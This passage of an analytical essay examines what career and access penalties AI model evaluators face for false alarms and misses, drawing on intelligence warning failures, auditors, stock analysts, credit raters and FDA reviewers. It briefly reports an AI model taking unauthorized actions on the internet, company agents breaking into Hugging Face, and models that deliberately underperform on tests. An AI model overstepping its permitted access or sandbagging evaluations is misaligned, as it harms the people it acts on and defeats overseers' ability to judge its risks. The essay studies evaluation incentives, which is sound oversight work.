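These cases don't show how a company would treat an evaluator whose alarm threatened a launch, because Opus 4.6 had been public for about three months when METR criticized the evidence on it, and the November reviews came well after July 15. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes assessments of companies' most capable internal models, which METR intends to repeat periodically rather than tie to releases. That schedule should reduce resentment, since a finding between launches delays fewer people. Companies might also treat a smaller group worse than METR, which is unusually prominent.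 A company that has publicly promised to work with outside evaluators would look bad if it dropped METR after an unwelcome report.

The UK AI Security Institute's experience in 2026 looks more like a loss of access after bad results. In July, the institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might withhold new models, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month.

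The order of events is consistent with a penalty for bad news but doesn't establish one. Almost all the problem runs in July involved Mythos 5, so the results don't explain OpenAI's reluctance well. If both companies held back for the same reason, it was probably something other than those results. Evidence that the companies discussed the July results when deciding on access would strengthen the case for a penalty.

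Penalties for misses are harder to trace because outside evaluators seldom decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If Opus 4.6 had turned out to be dangerous, METR would have been wrong about the risk, but it could have pointed to its criticism of the evidence, and Anthropic would probably have received most of the blame. None of the company decisions compared earlier has proved to be a miss, so they provide no evidence of how people would treat an outside evaluator who contributed to one.

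An outside evaluator can lose work for seeming too friendly to the AI companies, even if it is not known to have missed a dangerous capability. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too closely tied to the leading companies. Possible replacements include ordinary businesses, such as the defense contractor Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI for clients. An evaluator that wants to keep the companies' cooperation may therefore also have to avoid appearing dependent on them.

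### Governments as evaluators

Staff at a government institute may have more secure jobs than staff at a small nonprofit. A company's refusal to cooperate with the institute also attracts more attention, though publicity alone doesn't get the institute a model to test. Anthropic's decision in September made the news, whereas confidentiality may prevent a private evaluator from complaining when invitations stop.

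Government evaluators also depend on politicians, who set their budgets, choose their leaders and decide what they should study. In 2025, the British and US governments renamed their AI safety institutes, dropping the word "safety". In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* relayed a report that the US body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would get a new director, Chris Fall. Such changes show that politicians can redirect an institute without disputing any of its results, although a new name or director isn't a penalty for a finding.

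A minister's interests may differ from a company's. A minister trying to attract AI investment may dislike an alarm about a company that plans to build data centers in the country. One who has promised to protect the public may be more afraid of a miss, because opponents can ask why the government tested a dangerous model and found nothing. A government institute's willingness to raise an alarm could therefore change after an election or a reshuffle.

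Companies can also put pressure on evaluators through politicians. The US government shortened its testing window, reportedly after two chief executives complained, which affected the evaluators' work even though no company withdrew a model. Officials who expect such complaints have a reason to avoid provoking them, even if their own jobs are safe.

Governments may give private evaluators an alternative to working with companies. METR partners with the UK institute and provides technical help to the European AI Office. If a company cut METR off, that work could continue, and METR could still test public models. But it could no longer warn anyone about that company's models before release.

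## What intelligence analysts' experience of warning shows

Intelligence analysts have been deciding when to raise an alarm for far longer than AI evaluators, and official inquiries have examined many of their mistakes. Like AI evaluators, they work from incomplete evidence and report to people who will have to bear the burden of any response. Their history is only an analogy, but it includes cases in which a false alarm or a miss damaged someone's standing or ended a career.

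### Failing to warn and crying wolf

Strategic warning means noticing an important change in a threat and convincing officials of it while they still have time to prepare. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, describes how analysts face blame for failing to warn if they are too cautious and criticism for "crying wolf" if they warn too readily. An early warning gives officials time to act, but it rarely comes with hard evidence, so they may not believe it. An analyst who waits for better evidence will be more convincing but may speak too late.

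Officials have their own reasons to resist a warning. Davis writes that they dislike costly, unpopular or inconvenient countermeasures, and that they risk neglecting a real threat while guarding against an imaginary one. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government for 30 years, adds that a large mobilization alarms the public and may provoke the attack it was meant to deter (*Warning Intelligence*, 1987).

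Analysts can get a reputation for raising false alarms without making a mistake. Early in the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. According to Grabo, some of the warnings that reached the Dutch came from a senior officer in German military intelligence and were correct when he gave them. But after so many apparent false alarms, the French and Dutch failed to put their forces on alert for the attack of May 10, 1940.

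A warning can prevent the attack it predicts if the attacker cancels after losing surprise. The analyst then looks wrong. In 2002, neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a count of successful warnings, so people judged the analysts mostly by their failures.

Weather forecasting provides some evidence that false alarms make people less responsive. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes research linking frequent false alarms to more tornado deaths and injuries. After a tornado hit Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent.

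Grabo thinks that an analyst who always presents the worst case will lose all credibility, but that some dangers call for action even at a low probability, so analysts shouldn't wait until they are sure before warning of them. She believes the navy would probably have dispersed its fleet if analysts had put the chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10% in early December 1941.

Grabo (2002), *Anticipating Surprise*, also argues that in almost every warning failure somebody was right but didn't get a proper hearing. She recalls a meeting at which someone pointed out that warning specialists had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and China's later intervention. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, because nobody had believed them. Such cases are weak evidence that dissenters are usually right, since the majority was wrong by definition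 in every failure. To know how often to trust dissenters, one would also have to count those who predicted attacks that never came.

### Why a lower cutoff may not help

The political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reform can prevent intelligence failures altogether. The evidence is often ambiguous, he writes, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He thinks several popular remedies, including worst-case analysis and sanctions or incentives for analysts, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

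Worst-case analysis amounts to a very low alarm cutoff, which can make a country less safe even if analysts miss no attacks, because officials may respond to a smaller share of warnings. Suppose analysts watch 100 tense situations, five of which will end in an attack. With a high cutoff, they warn of three of the attacks and raise five false alarms. With a low cutoff, they warn of all five attacks and raise 45 false alarms. If officials respond to 80% of warnings in the first case but only 40% in the second, they will be ready for an average of 2.4 attacks with the high cutoff and 2.0 with the low one.

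An analyst who almost never warns can have an impressive record. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. With one forecast a year, he would have been right about 96% of the time while missing both world wars. An agency that promoted people for their share of correct forecasts would reward him.

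In *The Intelligence of Stupidity* (1979), the political scientist Steve Chan cautions against explaining warning failures by looking back at individual cases. Investigators usually study disasters, and they already know which of the many signals turned out to matter. Chan argues that accuracy alone is a poor way to judge warnings, and that one must also consider the policies they are meant to serve.

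### Israel in May and October 1973

The Yom Kippur War is a popular example of crying wolf. In May 1973, Israel went on alert for an attack that didn't come. Egypt and Syria did attack on October 6, and Israel had called up only part of its reserves that morning. The usual claim is that the false alarm in May had made it hesitate.

Published estimates of the May alert's cost start at about $10 million. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had taken the danger seriously, while military intelligence under Eli Zeira had thought war unlikely. Betts notes that Israel's commanders considered an attack more probable in May than in October. After May, Elazar had less credibility when he challenged intelligence officers, and he complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them. The evidence for this is thin, because Betts heard it from the scholar Michael Handel in 1977. If the account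 is accurate, the false alarm damaged Elazar's standing, which is a career penalty, and left him less able to influence his colleagues when he was right.

The false alarm explains the intelligence officers' own mistake less well, because they had not raised the alarm in May and so had no embarrassment to avoid in October. If anything, the quiet summer made their judgment look better than Elazar's.

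*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) gives other reasons for the miss. Israeli intelligence had an informal checklist, "the Concept", which assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack. Zeira therefore watched Egypt's airfields and believed its air force would not be ready before winter. But Egypt had dropped the idea of starting with air strikes and instead planned to cross the Suez Canal with ground troops.

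Egypt also made its preparations look routine. It had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts expected to see troops there in the autumn. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilizing reservists for that year's exercise. It then announced that it had released 20,000 of them.

These exercises may have done more than the May alert to dull Israel's reaction. Suppose five of them had passed without an attack. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, would put the chance of an attack during the sixth at about 14%. That is above the 10% that Grabo thinks would have been enough to disperse the fleet at Pearl Harbor. The quiet years gave analysts reason to worry less about the troops, but not to stop worrying.

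At least one correct warning stalled inside the army. On October 1 and 3, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote that the exercise might be a cover for war. His superior did not pass the reports to headquarters, where the prevailing view was that it was only an exercise. The superior seems to have acted more out of deference to that view than out of fear of another false alarm.

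The penalties for the miss were much heavier than those for the false alarm. Elazar seems to have lost influence because of the false alarm and then his job because of the miss. In April 1974, an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended removing him, Zeira and several other officers, including Siman-Tov's superior. It did not hold the prime minister or the defense minister directly responsible.

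The usual claim is partly right. The May alert probably weakened the man best placed to challenge Israeli intelligence, but the intelligence failure had other causes. The alert may not have been a false alarm in the ordinary sense, because historians disagree about whether Egypt planned to attack in May and then postponed.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Copple concludes from cases like this one that US military planners should prepare for war on the basis of ambiguous warning, judging by the adversary's posture and readiness. Planners often assume that they will receive "unambiguous" warning in the last days before a war. Copple describes a meeting at which officers tried to define the term for more than 90 minutes and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Before Pearl Harbor, the two American commanders in Hawaii knew that Washington had issued a war warning on November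 27, but they waited for clearer information about the threat.

In AI evaluation, acting on ambiguous warning would mean making precautionary calls without waiting for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. The alert of May 1973 was a response to ambiguous warning, but it was expensive, no attack followed, and the man who had taken the threat seriously lost influence. Copple mostly discusses cases in which an attack did come, which is the kind of selection Chan warns about. Those cases don't show how many unnecessary mobilizations a lower standard of evidence would cause.

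A country can limit this problem by taking first steps that cost little money. Davis describes a 1996 proposal to judge warning by whether the country was ready enough rather than by whether the attack surprised it. Analysts would help officials choose a sensible level of readiness for a general threat, without having to predict the day of an attack. An analyst judged this way would have less to lose from a year without an attack, if officials had agreed at the outset that the readiness was worth the money.

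Clear warnings don't always lead to action either. American and British intelligence warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine three months in advance, but Germany and France did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious. In an essay for The Cipher Brief, a former US intelligence officer blames the incentives of the officials who receive warnings. Officials who act on a warning face visible consequences if nothing happens and may get a reputation for crying wolf, while those who ignore a correct warning share the blame with colleagues and predecessors. The essay includes no data on officials' careers, and the Agranat Commission's recommendations show that named individuals can also be blamed for ignoring a danger.

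### The accuracy of Canadian forecasts

Famous failures are a poor guide to analysts' everyday work. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. For internal use, the analysts had given each forecast a probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that a country would decide to start a war within six months. Outside experts then established what had happened.

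The forecasts were very accurate. In 94% of cases, the analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50%. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, while those of the best experts in an earlier study of political forecasting explained about 20%.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found a formula that corrects for this by making every forecast more extreme. For example, it changes a forecast of 75% to 92% and one of 10% to about 1%. The formula reduces the typical gap between the analysts' probabilities and the real frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

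Underconfident forecasts can cause misses or false alarms, depending on how much evidence the reader requires before acting. An official who acts only above 80% will ignore a forecast of 75%, even though the event is about 92% likely. An official who acts on anything above 5% will respond to a forecast of 10%, even though the real chance is about 1%. If AI evaluators are similarly underconfident, they will cause misses at companies that require strong proof and false alarms at companies that act on slight suspicion.

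The underconfidence was greater for difficult questions and for questions important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are more careful when they have to defend a forecast to skeptical managers and officials, which would fit the idea that fear of being wrong affects judgment. But this explanation is an inference, because the study did not compare analysts under different amounts of pressure or record what happened to those who made mistakes.

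The analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, where a forecast is least useful, so they weren't hedging by constantly predicting a 50% chance. However, the study had to leave out many of the vaguest forecasts. About a third of the 2,315 unconditional predictions in the reports either had no number, because the analyst had used a word like "could" or "might", or had no clear outcome. An analyst who wanted to avoid blame would write this kind of forecast. Mandel and Barnes found that their overall results held up when they included rough scores for these cases, but nobody can tell whether the analysts were being vague to protect themselves.

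The questions may also have been easy. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out in their reply to the study, *Judging political judgment*, that the analysts had near-perfect scores on more than half of the questions, and that the experts who rated the questions' difficulty already knew the outcomes. Mandel and Barnes later studied about 2,000 more forecasts, which used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* again found high accuracy and underconfidence, and found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the good results.

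Neither result shows whether analysts worry more about false alarms or misses, because many of the forecasts, such as those about who would win an election, had nothing to do with danger. To find out, researchers would have to look separately at forecasts of attacks and other threats, and any one office makes relatively few of those.

### Punishing the most recent mistake

Analysts may fear different errors at different times. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that critics punish intelligence agencies for a miss, then for a false alarm, and then for a miss again. After a miss, an agency lowers its cutoff for issuing a warning and starts to raise false alarms. Once it has a reputation for false alarms, it raises the cutoff and becomes more likely to miss the next threat. Neither adjustment makes the agency better at telling real threats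 from imaginary ones.

Tetlock and Mellers's main example is the United States after September 11, 2001. Critics accused the intelligence agencies of missing signs of the attacks, and then of reading too much into the evidence when they concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. This shift from a miss to a false alarm fits the theory, but it is only one case, and political pressure may also have contributed to the mistake about Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers also don't measure the agencies' cutoffs before and after each failure.

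If this theory is right, the two opposed views of AI evaluators' incentives could be correct at different times. Evaluators would have most to fear from false alarms after a famous false alarm, and from misses after a famous miss. AI evaluation has had GPT-2, which many people remember as a false alarm, but no famous miss of a capability threshold. The theory would therefore predict a fairly high cutoff for raising an alarm now, and a sudden drop in that cutoff after the first disaster.

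OpenAI's precautionary call on GPT-6 Astra looks a little like such a drop, because it came only weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the breach was not a missed threshold, and Astra was much better at hacking than earlier models, so the company might have made the same call without it.

In their reply to the Canadian study, Tetlock and Mellers also say that people usually blame forecasters more for underestimating the chance of a major event than for overestimating it. They say an analyst whose only mistake was to miss the Third World War shouldn't expect public acclaim. This supports the view that misses are punished more than false alarms, at least when the missed event is enormous and everyone can see it.

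Agencies can also avoid both charges by being vague. Tetlock and Mellers invent a forecast about North Korea in which the current policy is "quite likely" to continue, but there is also "the possibility of sharp policy shifts" in either direction. Its author could claim to have been right whatever happened. In 1951, an official US estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had helped write it, asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018, *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*).

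AI companies are similarly vague when they say that a model "may" have crossed a threshold or that they "cannot rule out" that it has. Without a number, readers can't tell whether the evaluator means 5% or 50%.

Mandel and Tetlock worry that training that constantly warns analysts against overconfidence makes them underconfident. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) reports that analysts are often held accountable more for following procedures than for being right. An AI evaluator in the same position could escape blame for a miss by running every test in the protocol, even if the protocol left out the test that would have caught the dangerous capability.

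### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI evaluators have some advantages over intelligence analysts. They can rerun a test with better tools or ask another team to repeat it. Elazar had no such way to show, once May had passed, that the danger had been real. A model's abilities also don't disappear because someone has warned about them, whereas an enemy can call off an attack. An evaluator whose alarm is doubted may therefore be vindicated later, if the company provides the time and access for more tests.

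Unlike intelligence analysts, who face an enemy that picks the date, evaluators usually work to a product launch, which the company can postpone. But the managers who could grant more time are often the ones who would have to explain the delay, so the deadline may be just as hard to move in practice. Some models can deliberately do badly on tests, but evaluators don't usually face anything like Egypt's years of planned deception.

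Misses are probably much easier to hide in AI evaluation than in intelligence work. When an army launches an attack that the other side's analysts failed to predict, their error is obvious within hours, and a commission may soon ask who wrote what. The dismissals after 1973 are therefore a better guide to what would follow an AI catastrophe than to what would happen to an evaluator who missed a dangerous capability that nobody used.

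Analysts and evaluators are most alike in that both report to people who bear the cost of acting on a warning. A government that ignores a warning saves the expense of mobilizing, and a company that ignores one can also earn money from the launch, so its managers may be harder to persuade. An evaluator whose alarm came to nothing could keep the job but lose influence with those managers, as Elazar apparently did after May.

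## What the careers of auditors, stock analysts and drug reviewers show

The evidence on intelligence officers comes mostly from famous failures. For auditors, stock analysts and credit raters, researchers can compare thousands of judgments with later events, and can often see whether a client left or what job the person took next. The evidence on drug reviewers is more historical, but drug review is the profession where people most often think a false alarm is the less damaging mistake.

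### Auditors who warn that a company may fail

An auditor checks a company's yearly accounts for its investors and lenders. If the auditor has substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, usually over the next year, the audit report must include a warning called a going-concern opinion. Researchers usually count a warning as a false alarm if the company survives, and a report without one as a miss if the company goes bankrupt. This method is harsh on auditors because the warning, much like a precautionary call, expresses doubt and doesn't predict failure.

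Auditors often make both errors, if a false alarm is a warning to a company that doesn't enter bankruptcy within a year and a miss is a bankruptcy with no prior warning. *Are going concern issues disclosed in audit reports* examined 2,921 first-time warnings in the United States between 1999 and 2015. Only 16.8% of the companies entered bankruptcy within a year, so 83.2% of the warnings would count as false alarms. A 2013 research review by Elizabeth Carson and colleagues found that roughly 40% to 50% of American companies that went bankrupt had received no warning. *To be or not to be* studied 2,547 Swedish companies that went bankrupt in 2010 and found that auditors had seldom warned about them.

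The false alarms suggest that American auditors take misses seriously. If auditors warn whenever the chance of bankruptcy is above some cutoff, and they judge those chances correctly, the cutoff must be below 16.8%, the average chance for the companies they warned about. Under the earlier formula, a miss is then at least five times as bad for the auditor as a false alarm. The real ratio may be lower, because some of the surviving companies probably failed later or were in serious trouble short of bankruptcy. Auditors with a low cutoff can still miss many failures if they can't tell from the accounts which companies will fail.

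Auditors also lose clients over warnings. Carey, Geiger and O'Connell (2008) compared the Australian companies that received a first warning between 1994 and 1997 with similarly distressed companies that received clean reports. The companies with warnings were more likely to change auditors. The comparison with other distressed companies matters because a struggling company might change auditors anyway to save money. The study found no evidence that a warning made a company more likely to fail, so an auditor couldn't count on a warning to cause the failure that would prove the auditor right.

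Svanberg and Öhman (2014), in *Lost revenues associated with going concern modified opinions*, counted the fees that Swedish audit firms lost when small clients changed auditors or went bankrupt after a going-concern warning. Only the fees lost to auditor changes are clearly a penalty for the warning, since a client that was going to fail would have stopped paying anyway.

Some companies look for a lenient auditor to avoid a warning that they might fail. *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* estimated whether distressed companies kept or changed auditors for this reason. According to the American Accounting Association, an estimated 57% did. Only 16% of these shoppers received warnings, compared with 28% of the other companies. The shoppers may have been healthier, but their auditors also missed a larger share of the failures. This was clearest among companies that had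 changed auditors, and not among those that had shopped by keeping theirs.

An auditor who is about to lose a client has less reason to withhold a warning. Aier, Jones and colleagues found that outgoing auditors issued more going-concern opinions in their last year with a client (*An Examination of the Terminal Year in an Auditor-Client Relationship*). They think these auditors had more bargaining power, but some clients may have left because of the warning. Contract terms can also affect how much a client's threat to leave matters. *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* explains that Belgian companies must hire an audit firm for three years, so the threat is more credible in the third year than in the first two. An AI evaluator on a four-month assignment, like Apollo at OpenAI, is always close to the end of the contract.

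When an auditor misses a failure, investors who relied on the clean report can sue, and regulators can discipline the auditor. The American audit firm Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The next year, a court convicted Andersen of obstructing the investigation by destroying documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but by then thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron had lost their jobs. The case shows how badly a scandal can damage a whole firm, though the charge was about the documents, not the audit.

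A partner who leads an audit may weigh the risk of losing a client against the risk of a lawsuit differently from the firm. One client can be a large part of a partner's work, while the firm shares the cost of a lawsuit among many partners and insurers, so the partner might be more reluctant to issue a warning than the firm would like. The studies of lost clients can't test this because they only measure effects on the audit relationship or the firm's revenue. Since 2017, American regulators have required audit firms to name the lead partner, which has made individual careers easier to follow. AI companies' announcements rarely name the person who decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

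In the Swedish study of bankrupt companies, the four largest audit firms and auditors with higher fees were more likely to have given a warning. A large firm can more easily afford to lose a client and has a more valuable reputation to protect. Higher fees may also pay for more careful work.

### Stock analysts who bring good news

Stock analysts at brokerages forecast companies' earnings and find out within months whether they were right. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) covers about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. The study had no data on pay, so it used moves between ordinary brokerages and the ten most prestigious ones. It measured accuracy by ranking each analyst against others who covered the same stocks, and optimism by how often an analyst's forecasts exceeded the others' average.

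The table shows how an analyst's record over the previous three years affected the chance of each kind of move. In an average year, 2.7% of analysts at ordinary brokerages moved up, and 7.8% of those at prestigious ones moved down.

| Analyst's record | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate 10% | 52% lower | 62% higher |
| Most accurate 10% | 41% higher | 32% lower, not statistically significant |
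| Most optimistic 10% | 90% higher | 38% lower |
| Most pessimistic 10% | 6% lower, not statistically significant | 10% higher, not statistically significant |

The results for optimism compare analysts with similar accuracy, so they suggest that brokerages valued optimism separately from accuracy. Optimistic forecasts help sell shares and attract business from the companies analysts cover. Pessimists were not clearly penalized, but they missed out on the reward for optimism. Rewarding an AI evaluator for every clearance would raise the alarm cutoff as much as an equal penalty for every alarm.

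Accuracy mattered less when the employer had more to gain from good news. Being very inaccurate raised an analyst's yearly chance of moving down by about six percentage points if their brokerage had not recently helped to sell shares in any company they covered. The increase was about two points smaller if the brokerage had done so for 5% of the stocks they covered. The penalty for inaccuracy also shrank in the stock market boom of the late 1990s, from 8.1 points to 4.6. Optimism appeared to matter more during the boom as well, but that change could have been due to chance.

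Hong and Kubik's evidence also bears on the theoretical dispute about whether famous experts are more or less willing to take risks. Being very inaccurate raised the chance of moving down by 5.2 percentage points for most analysts, but by only 1.6 points for those whom investors had voted among the best in their industry. A strong reputation seems to have protected these analysts when they made mistakes. A well-known AI evaluator might similarly survive a false alarm that would ruin a newcomer.

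Inexperienced analysts had good reason to stay close to the consensus. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that they were more likely than experienced colleagues to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them for forecasts far from the consensus, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts made fewer such forecasts, as the theory of reputational herding predicts. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) likewise found that bold forecasts were more common among analysts with more experience, a better record or a larger employer.

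These findings are compatible with analysts being rewarded for optimism, because an analyst can be a little more optimistic than the consensus about many companies without making a bold forecast about any of them. The equivalent in AI evaluation might be someone who repeatedly gives a model the benefit of the doubt but never openly disagrees with other evaluators.

Analysts may also shade their forecasts to keep access to information. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts whose forecasts seemed designed to please a company's managers tended to be more accurate and less likely to be fired, and concluded that these analysts were currying favor in return for private information. The pattern held whether or not the brokerage did investment banking. AI evaluators who refuse companies' money but need access to their unreleased models are in a very similar position. The finding also makes it harder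 to treat accuracy as a sign of independence, because an analyst who pleases the managers may learn enough from them to make better forecasts.

### Credit raters and their next employers

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings and prefer high ones, which lower their borrowing costs. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues, 2018) tracked the careers of 177 Moody's analysts between 2002 and 2011. It measured accuracy partly by whether the rival agency S&P later moved its ratings toward the analyst's.

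Moody's seems to have rewarded analysts for accuracy and penalized them for pessimism. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate were 35% to 66% more likely to have a good career outcome, such as a promotion. Those who were one standard deviation more pessimistic were about 30% less likely to have one. An analyst who was more accurate and more pessimistic by these amounts would therefore have had roughly average prospects.

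Analysts whose downgrades caused a sharp fall in a company's share price were 36% to 53% less likely to do well the next year, even though investors evidently learned something from those downgrades. This resembles a penalty for bad news, although a falling share price doesn't prove that the downgrade was right. Companies that Moody's had downgraded were also about 50% more likely to get a new analyst the following year. The new analysts weren't noticeably more lenient, so the change may have soothed the client without improving its rating.

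Kisgen and colleagues acknowledge that Moody's may have valued other qualities that correlated with accuracy or optimism. They also cite earlier research showing that agencies paid by investors gave more timely ratings, which suggests that part of the problem comes from who pays for the ratings.

Many credit raters later work for the banks and companies whose debt they rated, and studies of these moves seem to contradict each other. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. It found that analysts about to change jobs inflated their ratings of their future employers, but not of the other companies they rated. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) found a similar bias among stock analysts in the year before a company they covered hired them.

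In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied 24,406 ratings that 245 Moody's analysts gave to securities backed by mortgages and other loans between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, so Kempf could measure each analyst's errors. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank. Optimism did not improve their chances overall, but analysts who were optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank.

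The prospect of such a job also seems to have made analysts work harder. Kempf estimated the effect from changes in banks' demand for staff and from the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year. When the chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, ratings became 38% to 44% more accurate.

An earlier draft of *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2017) suggests that studies disagree because they look at different groups. Studies of everyone who leaves a job tend to find that employers want skill, while studies of only those hired by an organization they had judged tend to find favoritism. For example, lawyers at the US financial regulator had better prospects at private law firms if they had been tough, but US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

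There are so few leading AI companies that an evaluator's most likely future employers are often the ones whose models they test. In Kempf's data, analysts were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they weren't rating as one whose products they were, so they could usually gain more from a general reputation for accuracy than from favors. An AI evaluator has fewer employers to impress with such a reputation. The staff links that critics of AI evaluators describe are therefore more worrying than Kempf's main result suggests, but they don't show that anyone has gone easy on a future employer.

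Even hiring based purely on skill can leave the public worse off. *When Public Information Goes Private* (2025) found that stock analysts who left for investment firms tended to be more accurate than those who stayed. Share prices then became less informative, especially for companies that few other analysts covered. If AI companies hire the best outside evaluators, their own tests may improve while outsiders become less able to check them.

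### Drug reviewers and the fear of approving a harmful drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Rejecting or delaying a good drug is equivalent to a false alarm, and approving a harmful one to a miss. Patients injured by an approved drug can often be identified, and they have doctors, lawyers and representatives in Congress who can speak for them. Patients who die while a useful drug awaits approval rarely learn that it could have saved them. Economists such as Milton Friedman have argued that reviewers therefore have reason to be too cautious. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticize approvals but none to investigate a failure to approve a drug.

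Frances Kelsey, the best-known reviewer in the FDA's history, became famous for refusing to approve a drug. In 1960 she received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, a company could start selling a new drug after a short waiting period unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept asking for more evidence, and the company complained to her superiors. Doctors then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. Had the drug been safe, she might have been remembered, if at all, as an obstructive official. Congress changed the law in 1962 so that companies needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

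In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's authority depends on its reputation with several audiences, including doctors, scientists, companies, politicians and patients. The agency can approve a delayed drug later, but it can't easily undo an approval without admitting a mistake, so officials who care about its reputation have a reason to wait. But different audiences can push in different directions, and delay can become the more damaging error for the agency when the people it harms organize. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists drew attention to the harm from delay by protesting at the FDA's headquarters, and the agency made experimental drugs available sooner.

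Deadlines can also change the balance between false alarms and misses. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency has set target dates for its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before those dates later had more safety problems, although the FDA disputed some of their data.

An alarm can be much less welcome after the FDA has approved a drug. In 2006 Rosemary Johann-Liang, an FDA safety official, supported a recommendation to put the agency's strongest warning about heart failure on the diabetes drug Avandia. She said her superiors reprimanded her and took away her authority to approve such recommendations. The FDA required the warning the following year. Her support for the warning implied that the existing label was inadequate, while a reviewer who raises an alarm about a new drug criticizes only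 the applicant. An AI evaluator might meet similar resistance when reporting a danger in a model that colleagues have already cleared.

These cases are weaker evidence about careers than the studies of financial analysts, because they don't compare reviewers who made different mistakes. They support the view that a harmful approval damages the agency more than a needless delay does, but it is less clear how much of that damage any one reviewer suffers.

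### Which features apply to AI evaluators

| Profession | Who pays | How errors become visible | Who can punish an error or an unwelcome call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | The audited company | A company fails after a clean report, or survives after a warning | Clients can leave, and investors can sue |
| Stock analysts | The brokerage, which profits from trading and deals | The next earnings report reveals both errors | Employers can pass them over, and companies can withhold information |
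| Credit raters | Usually the borrower | Defaults reveal misses, and rivals' ratings cast doubt on false alarms | Borrowers can complain or hire a rival |
| Drug reviewers | Taxpayers and drug companies | Injuries reveal misses, while lives lost to delay are hard to see | Politicians, the press and superiors |

Auditors and credit raters face a greater penalty for reporting bad news because they are paid by the organizations they judge. The same would be true of internal AI evaluators and outside ones with company contracts. But the FDA also gets money from the companies it judges, and a company that dislikes its decision can't take the drug to another American regulator. The ability to choose a different judge may therefore matter more than the money. In Gujarat, India, researchers tested both factors together by changing how factories' environmental auditors were chosen and paid.

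AI companies usually have that choice, even with government evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute is a public body like the FDA, but it can't keep a model off the market, so its staff have less protection from an unhappy company. Mandatory testing would make government evaluators more like drug reviewers, and they might become too cautious.

Misses are harder to see in AI evaluation than in any of these professions. The FDA is therefore a poor guide to AI evaluators' current incentives, because its caution comes from injuries that can be traced to an approved product. It might become a better guide after a disaster that investigators could trace to a particular model.

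Misses cost auditors more because investors rely on audit reports when they invest and can sue if the reports are wrong. People harmed by an AI model would find the company that released it a more obvious target than the evaluator, because the company has more money and made the final decision. If the company feared being sued, its managers could still pass that pressure on to internal evaluators. An outside evaluator that only advised the company would feel less of it, especially if its report was confidential.

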